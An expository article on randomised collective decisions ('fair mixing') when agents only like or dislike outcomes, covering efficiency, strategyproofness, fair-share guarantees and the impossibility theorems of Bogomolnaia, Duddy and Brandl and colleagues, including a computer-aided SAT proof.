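# Efficiency and fair shares in randomised collective decisions when people only like or dislike each outcome

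## What is a mixture of public outcomes, and what should it guarantee?

Groups often have to choose an outcome for all their members, such as a meeting time, a broadcasting schedule or a way to spend a common fund. Most voting theory is about rules that pick one winner, whereas fair mixing, also known as budget division, is about rules that give several outcomes a share each. In the simplest version, people say only which outcomes they like, and theorists ask how far one rule can avoid waste, reward honesty and protect minorities.

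A chess club meets once a week. Six of its ten members can come only on Tuesdays, and the other four only on Thursdays. If the club votes once and keeps to the winning day all year, it meets on Tuesdays and four members never play. Always meeting on Thursdays would be worse, because six members would never play. The club could instead meet on Tuesdays in six weeks out of ten and on Thursdays in the other four, so that everyone gets to play and the larger group plays more often.

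In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) start from the principle that selecting a single outcome is unfair on its face. They have in mind frequent, low-stakes decisions, and club meetings are one of their examples. For rare, high-stakes decisions, they keep the traditional view that a single winner is best and chance is a fallback, for instance to break ties.

### The model

There are n agents and a finite list of outcomes, of which only one can hold at a time. Each agent likes or dislikes each outcome, and the outcomes that agent i likes form her *like-set*, Lᵢ. The like-set is never empty, because someone who likes nothing gets nothing from any decision and so has no bearing on it. A *mixture* z gives each outcome a a share z(a) of zero or more, and the shares sum to 1. An agent's utility is the total share of the outcomes she likes:

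Uᵢ = Σ z(a), summed over the outcomes a in Lᵢ.

If a is Tuesday and b is Thursday, the mixture with z(a) = 0.6 and z(b) = 0.4 gives each Tuesday member a utility of 0.6 and each Thursday member 0.4. A member who could come on both days would have utility 1 under every mixture, so the choice of mixture would not affect her utility. Economists call these two-level preferences *dichotomous*.

A *rule* turns the reported like-sets into a mixture. The rules in this literature are usually anonymous, so that it makes no difference which agent sends which report, and neutral, so that relabelling the outcomes only relabels their shares. A rule that must name one winner cannot always be both. If each day gets five votes, something other than the votes has to break the tie. Moulin (2024) points out in *Fair Mixing and participatory democracy* that a mixture can split the tie. The model also treats two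 mixtures as equivalent if every agent has the same utility under both. If exactly the same people can come on Tuesdays at six and at seven, it does not matter how the club divides its Tuesdays between the two hours.

### Lottery, timetable or budget

A share can be a probability, a portion of time or a portion of money. The club could draw a day at random each week or write a timetable. A local public broadcaster can divide its hours between languages, and a city can divide funds between a library, a sports centre and a concert hall. *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2023) describes a seminar that polls its members and then meets on Wednesdays 10% of the time, Thursdays 50% and Fridays 40%, and a teacher who divides class time according to the students' interests.

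The mathematics is the same in each case, but people receive different things. A timetable gives the Thursday members actual Thursday meetings, while a single draw that settles the day for the whole year gives them a 40% chance of getting Thursday. A one-off lottery is fair only before the draw, because if the Thursday members lose, they are as badly off as under a majority vote.

The utility formula suits some readings better than others. It fits a lottery almost by definition, because an agent who cares only whether she will like the outcome drawn should rank lotteries by the probability that she does. For this reason, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2005), in *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences*, call that probability the canonical utility. The formula fits the timetable nearly as well, since a club member can count the meetings she can attend. It fits the division of a budget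 less well. Someone may want a playground and a path leading to it, and have little use for either alone, but the formula makes half the budget for each no better for her than the whole budget for the path. There are no diminishing returns, so the first tenth of the budget is worth as much to her as the last. She also cannot report that she likes one project much more than another, and the model does not allow for projects, such as a bridge, that are useless below some level of funding.

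*Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the recommended distribution depends on how donors value donations. One donor gives $900 and supports charities A, B and C. Another gives $100 and supports C and D. If each donor values the total that goes to charities she supports, the charities are perfect substitutes, and the only efficient distribution sends all $1,000 to C, the one charity both support. If each donor instead cares about the smallest amount received by any charity she supports, the charities are perfect complements, and the paper recommends $300 each for A, B and C and $100 for D. For perfect complements, the paper also presents a rule that is efficient, gives no donor a reason to lie about her preferences, and spends each donor's money only on charities she supports. When utility is the sum of shares, no rule can achieve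 even a weak version of that combination once there are enough agents and outcomes, so the conflict between these properties depends on how people value a budget as well as on how they vote.

Aziz and colleagues concede that the sum of shares is less natural for libraries and television than for clubs, but defend it as practical because likes and dislikes are easy to elicit. Results from this model should be interpreted with care when projects depend on one another or need some minimum amount to be useful.

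### Waste, honesty and turning up

A mixture is *efficient* if no other mixture gives every agent at least as much utility and some agent more. Suppose the club could also meet on Wednesdays, which suit three of the six Tuesday members and nobody else. Moving a Wednesday meeting to Tuesday helps three people and hurts no one, so an efficient timetable contains no Wednesdays. A mixture can also be inefficient when none of its outcomes can be replaced in this way.

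Every division of the year between Tuesday and Thursday meetings is efficient, including always meeting on the same day, because every meeting that one group gains the other loses. Efficiency therefore doesn't determine which division to choose.

A rule is *strategyproof* if no agent can raise her true utility, the total share of outcomes she really likes, by misreporting her like-set Lᵢ, whatever the others report. A typical temptation is to hide a popular like. For example, a member who is happy with two of three possible days may leave out the one that others are sure to secure and claim to like only the other. Under a strategyproof rule, she can report honestly without guessing what anyone else will do. The guarantee covers only agents who lie on their own. Aziz and colleagues recall from the 2005 article that no efficient rule in this model can also rule out profitable lies by coordinated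 groups.

*Participation* means that voting never hurts an agent. Her utility when she votes is at least what it would be if the rule used only the other agents' reports. A violation is called the no-show paradox. In the *strict* form, voting raises the utility of every agent who would get less than 1 by abstaining. Aziz and colleagues want the strict form for public budgeting because citizens whose vote changes nothing may stay at home, and the ballots then misrepresent public opinion.

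### Four sizes of fair share

A rule can meet all of these conditions except strict participation and still leave the Thursday members with nothing. The fairness conditions guarantee each person a minimum utility, and most of these conditions are based on the idea that each of the n agents owns a 1/n share of the decision.

- *Positive share*: every agent gets utility above zero.
- *Individual fair share*: every agent gets at least 1/n.
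- *Unanimous fair share*: each member of a group of s agents with identical like-sets gets at least s/n.
- *Group fair share*: for any s agents, the outcomes that at least one of them likes receive a total share of at least s/n.

Aziz and colleagues write both "Unanimous" and "Unanimity" Fair Share, and abbreviate either as UFS.

Each condition in the list follows from the one below it. If s agents have identical like-sets, all of them like any outcome that one of them likes, so group fair share guarantees each of them s/n. For a single agent, unanimous fair share is the same as individual fair share, which guarantees 1/n and therefore a positive share.

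None of the implications holds in reverse. Suppose agents 1 and 2 like only a, agent 3 likes only b, and agent 4 likes b and c. With four agents, the individual fair share is 0.25.

| Share of a | Share of b | Share of c | Utility of agents 1 and 2 | Utility of agents 3 and 4 | Strongest guarantee met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Positive share |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Individual fair share |
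| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Unanimous fair share |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Group fair share |

Positive share is a very weak condition. In the first row, it would still hold if b's share were one in a million. The second row gives everyone a quarter, but agents 1 and 2, who make up half the electorate and want the same thing, together get no more than one of them could have claimed alone. Unanimous fair share corrects this by raising a's share to at least 0.5.

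In the third row, agents 3 and 4 are also half the electorate and both like b, yet b and c together receive only a quarter. Unanimous fair share does not protect the pair, because agent 4 also likes c and so their like-sets differ. If agent 4 had not reported liking c, which is no use to anyone when b is available, the pair would have been entitled to a half. Group fair share protects the pair even though their like-sets differ.

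All four mixtures in the table are efficient, so efficiency does not ensure any of the guarantees. Group fair share, the strongest guarantee, does not ensure efficiency either. Shares of 0.5 for a, 0.25 for b and 0.25 for c satisfy it but are inefficient, because moving c's share to b would help agent 3 and hurt nobody. Agent 3 gets only 0.25 under that mixture, though she belongs to a pair that is due 0.5. Group fair share protects the group's joint claim, and it can leave one member with much less than another.

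Brandl and colleagues give an equivalent form of group fair share that is easier to picture. A mixture satisfies group fair share exactly when it can be produced by giving each agent 1/n of the total to divide among outcomes she likes. It is easy to see that any mixture produced this way satisfies group fair share, since s agents together assign s/n of the total to outcomes they like, and those outcomes therefore receive at least s/n between them. The third row fails because agents 3 and 4 would have to assign half the total to b and c, which together receive only a quarter.

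Duddy (2015) introduced this protection for groups in *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences* and called it proportional sharing. He argued that some rules satisfy the 1/n floor but are still unfair, and he had in mind subgroups such as a social class, a gender or an ethnic group. In a lottery, the condition gives each subgroup a fair probability that at least one member will like the result.

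### The utilitarian rule

The most obvious rule is the *utilitarian rule*, which selects the outcome that the most agents like. It is the same as approval voting, except that tied outcomes share the total equally instead of one being chosen.

Six of the ten club members like only a, and four like only b. The utilitarian rule picks only a, which gives six members utility 1 and four members utility 0, for a sum of 6. Proportional shares of 60% and 40% would give six members 0.6 and four members 0.4, for a sum of 5.2.

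The utilitarian rule is efficient because it maximises the sum of utilities. In any mixture, each outcome adds to this sum its share multiplied by the number of agents who like it. The sum is therefore a weighted average of those numbers, and it is largest when all the weight is on outcomes liked by the most agents. If another mixture gave every agent at least as much utility as the utilitarian one and some agent more, its sum would be higher, which is impossible.

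We can prove strategyproofness with a short check of cases, holding the other agents' reports fixed. If agent i reports honestly, each outcome she likes already has her support.

- If all the winners are outcomes she likes, she has utility 1 and cannot do better.
- If all the winners are outcomes she dislikes, they won without her. She cannot take votes away from them, and she has no further votes to give to what she likes, so her utility stays at 0.
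- If outcomes she likes tie with outcomes she dislikes, withdrawing support from a liked winner removes it from the tie, and adding support for a disliked outcome can only strengthen the wrong side.

The rule is also anonymous and neutral, which gives it nearly all the properties one might want in a voting rule, but it does not guarantee each member a minimum share. The four Thursday members get zero, so positive share and the three stronger guarantees fail. The size of the majority makes no difference. With five votes each, b gets half the total, but if one Thursday member switches to Tuesday, b gets nothing. The remaining Thursday members could then stay at home without affecting the result, so strict participation also fails, although voting never harms them.

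For this club, individual fair share requires only that each day get at least a tenth of the meetings, but unanimous fair share requires at least 60% for a and at least 40% for b. These minimums sum to 100%, so only the proportional mixture satisfies them.

### Where the model comes from

The 1/n floor predates the voting model and goes back to Hugo Steinhaus's work in the 1940s on dividing a cake among people who value its parts differently. Barbanel's *The Geometry of Efficient Fair Division* gives the standard statement, which is that each of n players is guaranteed a piece that he or she thinks is at least 1/n of the whole. Cake is a private good, so a slice that one person eats is lost to the others. In a public decision, one outcome can serve many people, as a Tuesday meeting serves everyone who can come on Tuesdays, so people with tastes in common can often all do much better than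 1/n.

The use of chance in voting rules has a separate origin in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977), which studied rules that take a ranking without ties from each voter and return a probability for each alternative. One of Gibbard's examples is to draw a ballot at random and adopt its first choice. In the chess club, this gives Tuesday a probability of 60% and Thursday 40%, which are their proportional shares. Another example is to draw two alternatives at random and hold a majority vote between them. Both rules are strategyproof, but Gibbard considered them unattractive. He proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a random choice among rules in which either one voter has all the influence or only two fixed alternatives can ever win, so voters who submit rankings can hope for little better.

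Requiring efficiency as well narrows the options further. With at least three alternatives, a scheme that never adopts an alternative everyone ranks below some other must choose a dictator at random. If the lottery itself must be efficient, the dictator must be fixed. Drawing a ballot at random fails this second requirement when, for example, two voters have opposite first choices and share a second choice that each likes almost as much. Both would rather have the second choice for certain than toss a coin between their first choices, but drawing a ballot never selects it in this case.

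This result does not apply when voters only like or dislike each outcome, because Gibbard's rules must work for every possible ranking, including those with outcomes between the best and the worst. A voter with only two levels of preference has no second choice whose value they could understate. Moulin notes that no rule for general preferences is efficient, strategyproof and anonymous at once, whereas the utilitarian rule has all three properties when preferences are dichotomous.

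Bogomolnaia and colleagues set out the dichotomous model, which is still widely used, in their 2005 article. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, credit its popularity to the ballot, which takes voters little effort relative to what it lets them express. Bogomolnaia and colleagues proved that the utilitarian rule has the good properties above, then examined what happens if every agent must also be guaranteed something. They considered two floors, 1/n and the fraction of all feasible outcomes that the agent likes, which is what she would get if the group drew an outcome uniformly at random. No rule that is efficient, strategyproof, anonymous and neutral can guarantee either floor in problems of every size. According to Brandl and colleagues, the 2005 result for the 1/n floor covers problems with at least five agents and at least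 17 outcomes. Duddy found that with at most four agents or at most three outcomes, a rule with all four properties can meet even the group guarantee.

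## How can a mixture of good outcomes be wasteful?

An outcome is *dominated* if another outcome has all the same supporters and at least one more. In the chess club, Tuesday dominates Wednesday. An efficient mixture never gives a share to a dominated outcome, but a mixture of undominated outcomes can still be inefficient.

### Five agents and four outcomes

The smallest counterexample has five agents and four outcomes. Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy (2022) use it to introduce the problem in *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice*, and it appears with small variations throughout this literature.

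| Agent | Like-set | Utility when c and d get half each | Utility when a and b get half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a} | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | {a, c} | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | {a, d} | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | {b, c} | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | {b, d} | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Agents 1, 2 and 3 support a, agents 4 and 5 support b, agents 2 and 4 support c, and agents 3 and 5 support d. None of these groups contains another, so no outcome is dominated. But if the agents divide their time equally between c and d, agent 1 gets nothing. Dividing it equally between a and b would give her half the time and leave everyone else's share unchanged.

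The same is true of any mixture in which c and d both have a positive share. Moving equal amounts from c to a and from d to b gives agent 1 more of a and takes nothing away. The other agents exchange equal amounts of outcomes they like. Agent 2 exchanges c for a, agent 3 exchanges d for a, agent 4 exchanges c for b, and agent 5 exchanges d for b. For example, a ten-week timetable with four weeks of a and two weeks each of b, c and d becomes one with six weeks of a and four of b. Agent 1 can then attend six meetings instead of four, and everyone else can attend as many as before.

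The two moves have to be made together. Moving time from c to a helps agents 1 and 3 but hurts agent 4, and moving time from d to b helps agent 4 but hurts agent 3. A committee that considered one replacement at a time would reject both and miss the improvement.

### Before and after the draw

When the mixture is a lottery, economists distinguish two kinds of efficiency. A lottery is efficient after the draw, or *ex post*, if every outcome it can select is undominated. It is efficient before the draw, or *ex ante*, if no other lottery gives every agent at least as good a chance of a liked outcome and some agent a better one. *Ex ante* efficiency is the same as efficiency for mixtures in general, and it implies *ex post* efficiency.

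The even lottery between c and d is efficient only after the draw. If the draw selects c, agents 2 and 4 are satisfied, and any other outcome would disappoint at least one of them. Before the draw, the lottery is wasteful because it gives agent 1 no chance of an outcome she likes when she could have an even chance. If the mixture is a timetable instead of a lottery, agent 1 misses actual meetings that she could have attended.

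Choosing c for certain and choosing d for certain are both efficient. A coin toss between them is the wasteful lottery in the table, even though it looks like a fair compromise when some agents want c and others want d. Echenique and colleagues stress that compromises of this kind can turn two efficient lotteries into an inefficient one. Rules that give everyone a fair share often work by averaging over the agents' separate claims, and some of these rules choose wasteful mixtures.

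### When waste is impossible

Aziz and colleagues list three conditions, any one of which makes every mixture of undominated outcomes efficient:

- there are at most three outcomes;
- there are at most four agents;
- the outcomes can be put in a line so that every like-set is an interval, meaning a run of neighbours without gaps.

They credit the first two to Duddy's *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences*.

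With only three outcomes, a mixture of undominated outcomes cannot be wasteful. Any improvement moves share between outcomes, so either a single outcome loses share or a single outcome gains it. Suppose that only b loses share. An agent who likes b is no worse off only if she likes every outcome that gains, so all of b's supporters like all the gaining outcomes. An agent who is better off must then dislike b and like one of the gaining outcomes, and that outcome dominates b. A similar argument applies when only one outcome gains. Waste among undominated outcomes therefore requires at least two outcomes to lose share and at least two to gain it, as in the five-agent example.

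The interval condition holds, for instance, when a group chooses a start time for an evening meeting and each member is free for one unbroken stretch. To prove that the condition rules out waste, Aziz and colleagues compare running totals. They remove the dominated outcomes, merge outcomes with exactly the same supporters, and number the rest from 1 to K along the line. They then take a mixture z of these outcomes and suppose that another mixture y gives every agent at least as much utility.

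1. For each k below K, some agent likes outcome k but not outcome k + 1. Otherwise k + 1 would dominate k or have the same supporters. Her like-set is a run that ends at k.
2. When k is 1, this agent likes only outcome 1, so y must give outcome 1 at least as large a share as z does. When k is 2, she likes either outcome 2 alone or outcomes 1 and 2. In both cases, y gives the first two outcomes together at least as much as z does. Continuing along the line, y gives the first k outcomes together at least as much as z does, for every k.
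3. The same reasoning from the other end of the line shows that y gives outcomes k + 1 to K together at least as much as z does.
4. Each mixture sums to 1, so y cannot give more to one end of the line without giving less to the other. The running totals are therefore equal at every k, and y is the same mixture as z.

An improving mixture y need only include undominated outcomes, because any share it gave to a dominated outcome could move to an undominated outcome that dominates it without hurting anybody.

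The outcomes in the five-agent example cannot be lined up in this way. Agents 2 to 5 like four different pairs of outcomes, and each pair would have to be neighbours, but a row of four outcomes has only three pairs of neighbours.

Echenique and colleagues extend the interval result to agents with full rankings, if each agent has an ideal point on the line and, on each side of that point, prefers outcomes closer to it. Without such a line, waste can occur in smaller groups with full rankings than with likes and dislikes. In one of their examples, three agents rank six outcomes. An equal lottery over three outcomes gives each agent her second, fourth and sixth choices with equal probability, while an equal lottery over the other three would give each agent her first, third and fifth.

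### Weighing the agents

There is also a test that works for every profile of like-sets. Give each agent i a weight wᵢ above zero, and let an outcome's score be the total weight of its supporters. A mixture is efficient exactly when, for some choice of positive weights, it maximises

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

Brandl and colleagues state this result for the like-or-dislike model, and Echenique and colleagues attribute a version for general preferences to Carroll (2010). The technique is standard, and *On the complexity of Pareto-optimal and envy-free lotteries* (2023) uses it and calls it the weighted sum method.

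One direction follows from the argument used to show that the utilitarian rule is efficient. Every weight is positive, so any improvement would raise the weighted sum.

The other direction uses a *linear programme*, a problem of maximising a linear expression subject to linear constraints. Given an efficient mixture z, we look for the mixture with the largest sum of utilities among those that give every agent at least what she has at z. Since z is efficient, none of these mixtures has a larger sum than z, so z is a solution. The duality theorem of linear programming then gives a number λᵢ ≥ 0 for each agent i's constraint, such that z still maximises the sum if we drop these constraints and multiply each agent i's utility by 1 + λᵢ. The numbers 1 + λᵢ are the positive weights we need.

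The same programme can check whether a given mixture is efficient, and Moulin notes that this check is a linear programme. If the largest sum equals the sum at the given mixture, the mixture is efficient. If the largest sum is greater, the solution is an improvement that hurts nobody. Computers can solve such programmes quickly even with many agents and outcomes.

In the five-agent example, different weights lead to different sets of winning outcomes.

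| Weights of agents 1 to 5 | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Score of d | Mixtures that maximise the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | a alone |
| 1, 1, 1, 2, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | any mixture of a, b and c |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | any mixture of a, b and d |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | every mixture |

The last row is not a valid test, because agent 1 has weight zero and so her outcome doesn't affect the sum. With positive weights, c and d can't both have the top score. Each agent supports exactly one of a and b, so the scores of a and b add up to the weight of all five agents. The scores of c and d add up to the weight of everyone except agent 1, which is less. The efficient mixtures in this example are therefore exactly those that give no share to c or no share to d.

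As with the utilitarian rule, a mixture's weighted sum is an average of the outcomes' scores, so it is as large as possible exactly when every outcome with a positive share has the top score. Efficiency therefore depends only on which outcomes have a positive share, not on how large the shares are. If a mixture that gives a, b and c positive shares is efficient, so is every other mixture of them, including those that leave some out. A mixture of 98% a and 1% each of c and d is inefficient, as is an even split between c and d, although there is much less to gain by correcting the first.

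### A test for the whole profile

Echenique and colleagues use the weights to identify the profiles where this kind of waste cannot occur. With like-or-dislike preferences, all mixtures of undominated outcomes are efficient exactly when some set of positive weights gives all the undominated outcomes the same score. If such weights exist, every one of these mixtures maximises the same weighted sum, so all of them are efficient. Conversely, if every mixture is efficient, then so is the one that gives all the undominated outcomes equal shares, and the weights that prove its efficiency must give each of those outcomes the top score.

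The criterion is easy to apply when every undominated outcome has the same number of supporters, because equal weights are enough. The chess club needs unequal weights, because its undominated days are Tuesday, which suits six members, and Thursday, which suits the other four. Weights of 1/6 for each Tuesday member and 1/4 for each Thursday member give both days a score of 1, so every division of the year between them is efficient.

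It also leads to a short proof of the four-agent result, which Echenique and colleagues derive in much this way. Three or fewer undominated outcomes with different sets of supporters cannot produce waste, so we may assume there are at least four. If all of them have the same number of supporters, equal weights work. If not, at least one has either one supporter or three, because an outcome that all four agents liked would dominate the rest.

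- If only agent 4 supports some outcome, she likes no other undominated outcome, since one with further supporters would dominate it. The other three agents must then account for at least three outcomes, none of whose supporter groups contains another. Because the numbers of supporters differ, these have to be the three possible pairs. Giving agent 4 a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1 makes every score 2.
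- If agents 1, 2 and 3 all support some outcome, agent 4 must like every other undominated outcome, or this one would dominate it. Because the numbers differ, each of the others has agent 4 and one of the first three agents as its supporters. The same weights make every score 3.

With a fifth agent, it is possible to build the example in which no weights work.

Echenique and colleagues also give an equivalent condition without weights. Waste is possible exactly when there are two equally long lists of undominated outcomes, with no outcome in common, such that every agent likes at least as many entries on the first as on the second and some agent likes more. In the five-agent example, the first list is a, b and the second is c, d. Agent 1 likes one entry on the first list and none on the second, while the others like one on each.

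An outcome may have to appear on a list more than once. Suppose six agents have the like-sets {p, g}, {p, h}, {q, g}, {q, h}, {r, g} and {r, h}. Each of p, q and r has two supporters, g and h have three each, and none is dominated. Suppose also that the first list has g and h three times each, and the second has p, q and r twice each. Every agent then likes three entries on the first list and only two on the second, so all six can gain at once, whereas only agent 1 could in the five-agent example.

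### How much could everyone gain?

Efficiency is a yes-or-no property, so Aziz and colleagues also measure how inefficient a mixture is. Their *efficiency factor* is the smallest number e such that some feasible mixture gives every agent at least 1/e times her current utility. A factor of 0.5 means that everyone's utility could double at the same time.

The factor can also be found with a linear programme. Let Uᵢ be agent i's present utility, and let y be the mixture we are looking for:

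maximise t, subject to Σ y(a) ≥ t × Uᵢ for every agent i, where the sum is over the outcomes a in Lᵢ.

The shares in y must be zero or more and sum to 1, as in any mixture. The current mixture meets all the constraints when t is 1, so the largest t is at least 1. The efficiency factor is 1/t for this largest t.

In the six-agent example, random priority (a strategyproof rule that satisfies agents in turn in a random order) gives shares of 1/9 each to p, q and r and 1/3 each to g and h. Every agent then has a utility of 1/9 + 1/3 = 4/9. Giving half to g and half to h would raise everyone's utility by an eighth, to 1/2, so t is at least 9/8. No outcome has more than three supporters, so the six utilities sum to at most 3 and someone must get 1/2 or less. Therefore t is exactly 9/8, and the efficiency factor is 8/9, or about 89%.

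An efficient mixture always has a factor of 1, since a larger t would describe an improvement, but an inefficient mixture can also have a factor of 1. In the five-agent example, the even split between c and d is inefficient because agent 1's utility could rise from 0 to 0.5 without hurting anyone. Agent 1 does not limit t, since any multiple of her current utility is still 0. However, each of the four outcomes has exactly two supporters among agents 2 to 5, so the utilities of these four agents sum to 2 under every mixture. Each of them now has 0.5, so they cannot all gain at once. The largest t is therefore 1, and so is the factor.

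The factor t is 1 for every mixture in that example. The programme looks for a gain that all agents can share in proportion to their current utilities, so one agent who cannot gain keeps t at 1. The other programme, which maximises the sum of utilities without letting anyone lose, detects the waste. For the even split between c and d, it finds a possible gain of 0.5, all for agent 1.

The efficiency factor also differs from the *welfare ratio*, which is the sum of utilities divided by the largest possible sum and can be below 1 even for an efficient mixture.

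A wasteful mixture can have a factor of 1 because some agents' weights can be zero. An efficient mixture must maximise a weighted sum in which every agent has a positive weight. By the duality theorem, a factor of 1 requires only that the mixture maximise a sum with weights of zero or more, as long as some agent with positive utility has a positive weight. The even split between c and d does this with the weights 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, where the agent with zero weight is the only one who could gain.

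## Can one rule be efficient, strategyproof and give everyone a share?

When there are at least six agents and four outcomes, no rule can be efficient and strategyproof and give every agent a positive share, however small. Positive share is the weakest of the four fairness guarantees, so the same conflict arises with individual, unanimous and group fair share.

Brandl and colleagues illustrate the problem with Amazon's scheme of donating 0.5% of the price of a purchase to a charity chosen by the customer. Suppose customers could approve several charities. If one customer approves A and B and another approves B and C, sending both donations to B suits both better than splitting the money. But customers have little reason to take part unless at least one charity they approve receives something. With enough customers and charities, any scheme that meets this condition either is inefficient or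 gives some customer a reason to lie.

### The theorems and their sizes

In their 2005 article, Bogomolnaia and colleagues proved the conflict for the 1/n floor and suspected that it would remain even if the floor were much lower. They offered as "a challenging conjecture" that no efficient and strategyproof rule guarantees everyone a positive share. They proved only a weaker version, and could not determine whether anonymity or neutrality was necessary.

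*Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences* (Duddy) shows that no anonymous and neutral rule satisfies group fair share, efficiency and strategyproofness when there are at least five agents and four outcomes. Group fair share is a stronger requirement than the 1/n floor, so an impossibility based on it excludes fewer rules, but this one applies to much smaller problems.

The *conditional utilitarian rule* meets all three requirements in small problems. It splits each agent's 1/n equally among the most widely liked outcomes in her like-set. The rule is strategyproof and satisfies group fair share for problems of any size. It never gives a share to a dominated outcome, because anyone who likes a dominated outcome also likes the one that dominates it, which has more supporters. With at most four agents or at most three outcomes, every mixture of undominated outcomes is efficient, so the rule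 is efficient.

Brandl and colleagues proved the conjecture in 2021, sixteen years after the article appeared. They also found a much shorter proof for rules that are anonymous and neutral.

| Source | Guarantee | Agents | Outcomes | Assumes anonymity and neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogomolnaia and colleagues | Individual fair share | 5 or more | 17 or more | Yes |
| *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences* | Group fair share | 5 or more | 4 or more | Yes |
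| Brandl and colleagues, short proof | Positive share | 5 or more | 4 or more | Yes |
| Brandl and colleagues, computer-aided proof | Positive share | 6 or more | 4 or more | No |

Later accounts report these sizes differently. The figure of 17 outcomes for the 2005 theorem comes from Brandl and colleagues, and the article's abstract gives no sizes. Moulin, who co-wrote the article, gives five agents and five outcomes, but for positive share instead of the 1/n floor. This is compatible with the table because Moulin defines rules as anonymous and neutral, and under those assumptions five agents and four outcomes are already enough. Aziz and colleagues state the theorem without sizes because the rules they study have to work for every number of agents and outcomes.

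The table leaves a gap because neither theorem on positive share settles the case of exactly five agents when the rule may favour some agents or outcomes over others.

### A proof with a single lie

The short proof uses only two profiles, where a *profile* is a list of everyone's like-sets. Suppose a rule is anonymous, neutral, efficient and strategyproof, and gives everyone a positive share. Let the true like-sets of agents 1 to 5 be {a}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {a, b}.

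1. If b and c trade names, agents 2 and 5 trade like-sets and nothing else changes. An anonymous and neutral rule must therefore give b and c equal shares.
2. Agent 4 likes only b and c, so positive share requires both of these shares to be above zero.
3. Agent 5 dislikes c, so her utility is below 1.
4. Now suppose that agent 5 reports {b, d} instead. The reports are then {a}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}, which is the five-agent example of waste. If c and d trade names, agents 2 and 3 trade like-sets, and so do agents 4 and 5. The rule must therefore give c and d equal shares.
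5. In that example, any mixture that gives both c and d a share is inefficient. Both shares must be zero, and a and b receive the whole total.
6. Agent 5 really likes a and b, so her utility is now 1. She has gained by lying, and the rule is not strategyproof.

Agent 5 hides her support for a, the most popular outcome, and claims to like d, which she dislikes. The lie does not hurt her because d gets no share. It helps her because the rule must now treat c and d alike, and giving both a share would be inefficient.

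The proof also works with more than five agents. If the extra agents like all four outcomes, their utility is always 1, and they don't affect the symmetry or efficiency of a mixture. Extra outcomes that nobody likes make no difference either, because an efficient rule gives them zero probability.

Without anonymity and neutrality, a rule can avoid the contradiction in two ways. It could satisfy agent 4 with b alone and give c nothing when agent 5 is honest, so that agent 5 already has utility 1. Or it could give a share to c but not to d when agent 5 lies, which is efficient and leaves agent 5 with utility less than 1. A proof that covers such rules has to consider many more profiles.

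### The computer-aided proof

Brandl and colleagues used a *SAT solver*, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. Geist and Peters, in *Computer-aided Methods for Social Choice Theory*, illustrate the technique by asking whether a strategyproof voting rule for three voters and three alternatives can always elect an alternative that a majority ranks first. There are 216 possible profiles and three possible winners for each, so 648 variables can describe any rule. The requirements become 12,048 conditions, and a solver finds in less than a second that no rule satisfies them all. Another program then extracts a minimal set of conditions that cannot all hold. Here, that set contains nine conditions on five profiles and translates into a proof of a few paragraphs.

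Fair mixing does not fit this format directly, because a share can be any number between 0 and 1. Brandl and colleagues therefore track only a mixture's *support*, the set of outcomes with a positive share. With four outcomes there are 15 possible supports. Positive share depends only on the support, since an agent has positive utility exactly when the support includes an outcome she likes. The weighted-sum test implies that the same is true of efficiency.

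Strategyproofness depends on the sizes of the shares, not just on the support (the set of outcomes with a positive share). An agent may gain by lying even if the support stays the same, for example by raising her utility from 0.3 to 0.4. Brandl and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, *pessimistic strategyproofness*. As they apply it, a lie succeeds only if it raises the liar's utility from below 1 to exactly 1. An agent has utility 1 when she likes every outcome in the support, so this condition depends only on the support. Weakening the condition strengthens the theorem, which then excludes even rules that prevent only lies of this kind.

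The problem was still too large to solve at once. Each of six agents has 15 possible like-sets, which gives about 11 million profiles and, with 15 supports for each, about 170 million variables. Anonymity and neutrality reduce the number of variables to about 33,000, which is easy for a solver. Brandl and colleagues first dropped neutrality and found a contradiction that involves only 81 profiles. They then dropped anonymity too, and gave the solver only those 81 profiles and the ones that result from permuting the six agents. This required about 870,000 variables and produced a contradiction that involves 386 profiles.

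The proof starts from a profile P in which agents 1 to 6 have the like-sets {b}, {c}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {c, d}. Outcomes b and c must both have positive probability, because agent 1 likes only b and agent 2 likes only c. Outcomes a and d cannot both have positive probability, because moving equal amounts from a to b and from d to c would help agents 1 and 2 and hurt nobody. The support is therefore {b, c}, {a, b, c} or {b, c, d}.

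Suppose d has no share in P. The first link of the chain leads to a profile Q, which is the same as P except that agent 3 likes {a, b, c} instead of {a, b}.

- In Q, agents 3 and 4 support a, and agents 2, 3, 4 and 6 support c. Outcome c dominates a, so a gets nothing, and the support is either {b, c} or {b, c, d}.
- If agent 3 hid her liking for c, the reports would be those of P. By assumption, the rule would then give the whole total to a, b and c, and her utility would be 1.
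- To leave her no reason to lie, the rule must also give her utility 1 when she is honest. Outcome d therefore has no share in Q, and the support is {b, c}.

Each further link changes one agent's report and uses the same kind of reasoning. After 191 profiles, the chain returns to P and requires d to have a share there, which contradicts the assumption. The remaining 195 profiles rule out the other case, in which d has a share in P. The two cases are symmetric under swapping a with d and agents 3 and 4 with agents 5 and 6. But a rule that may favour some agents can treat the two cases differently, so the proof needs a chain for each.

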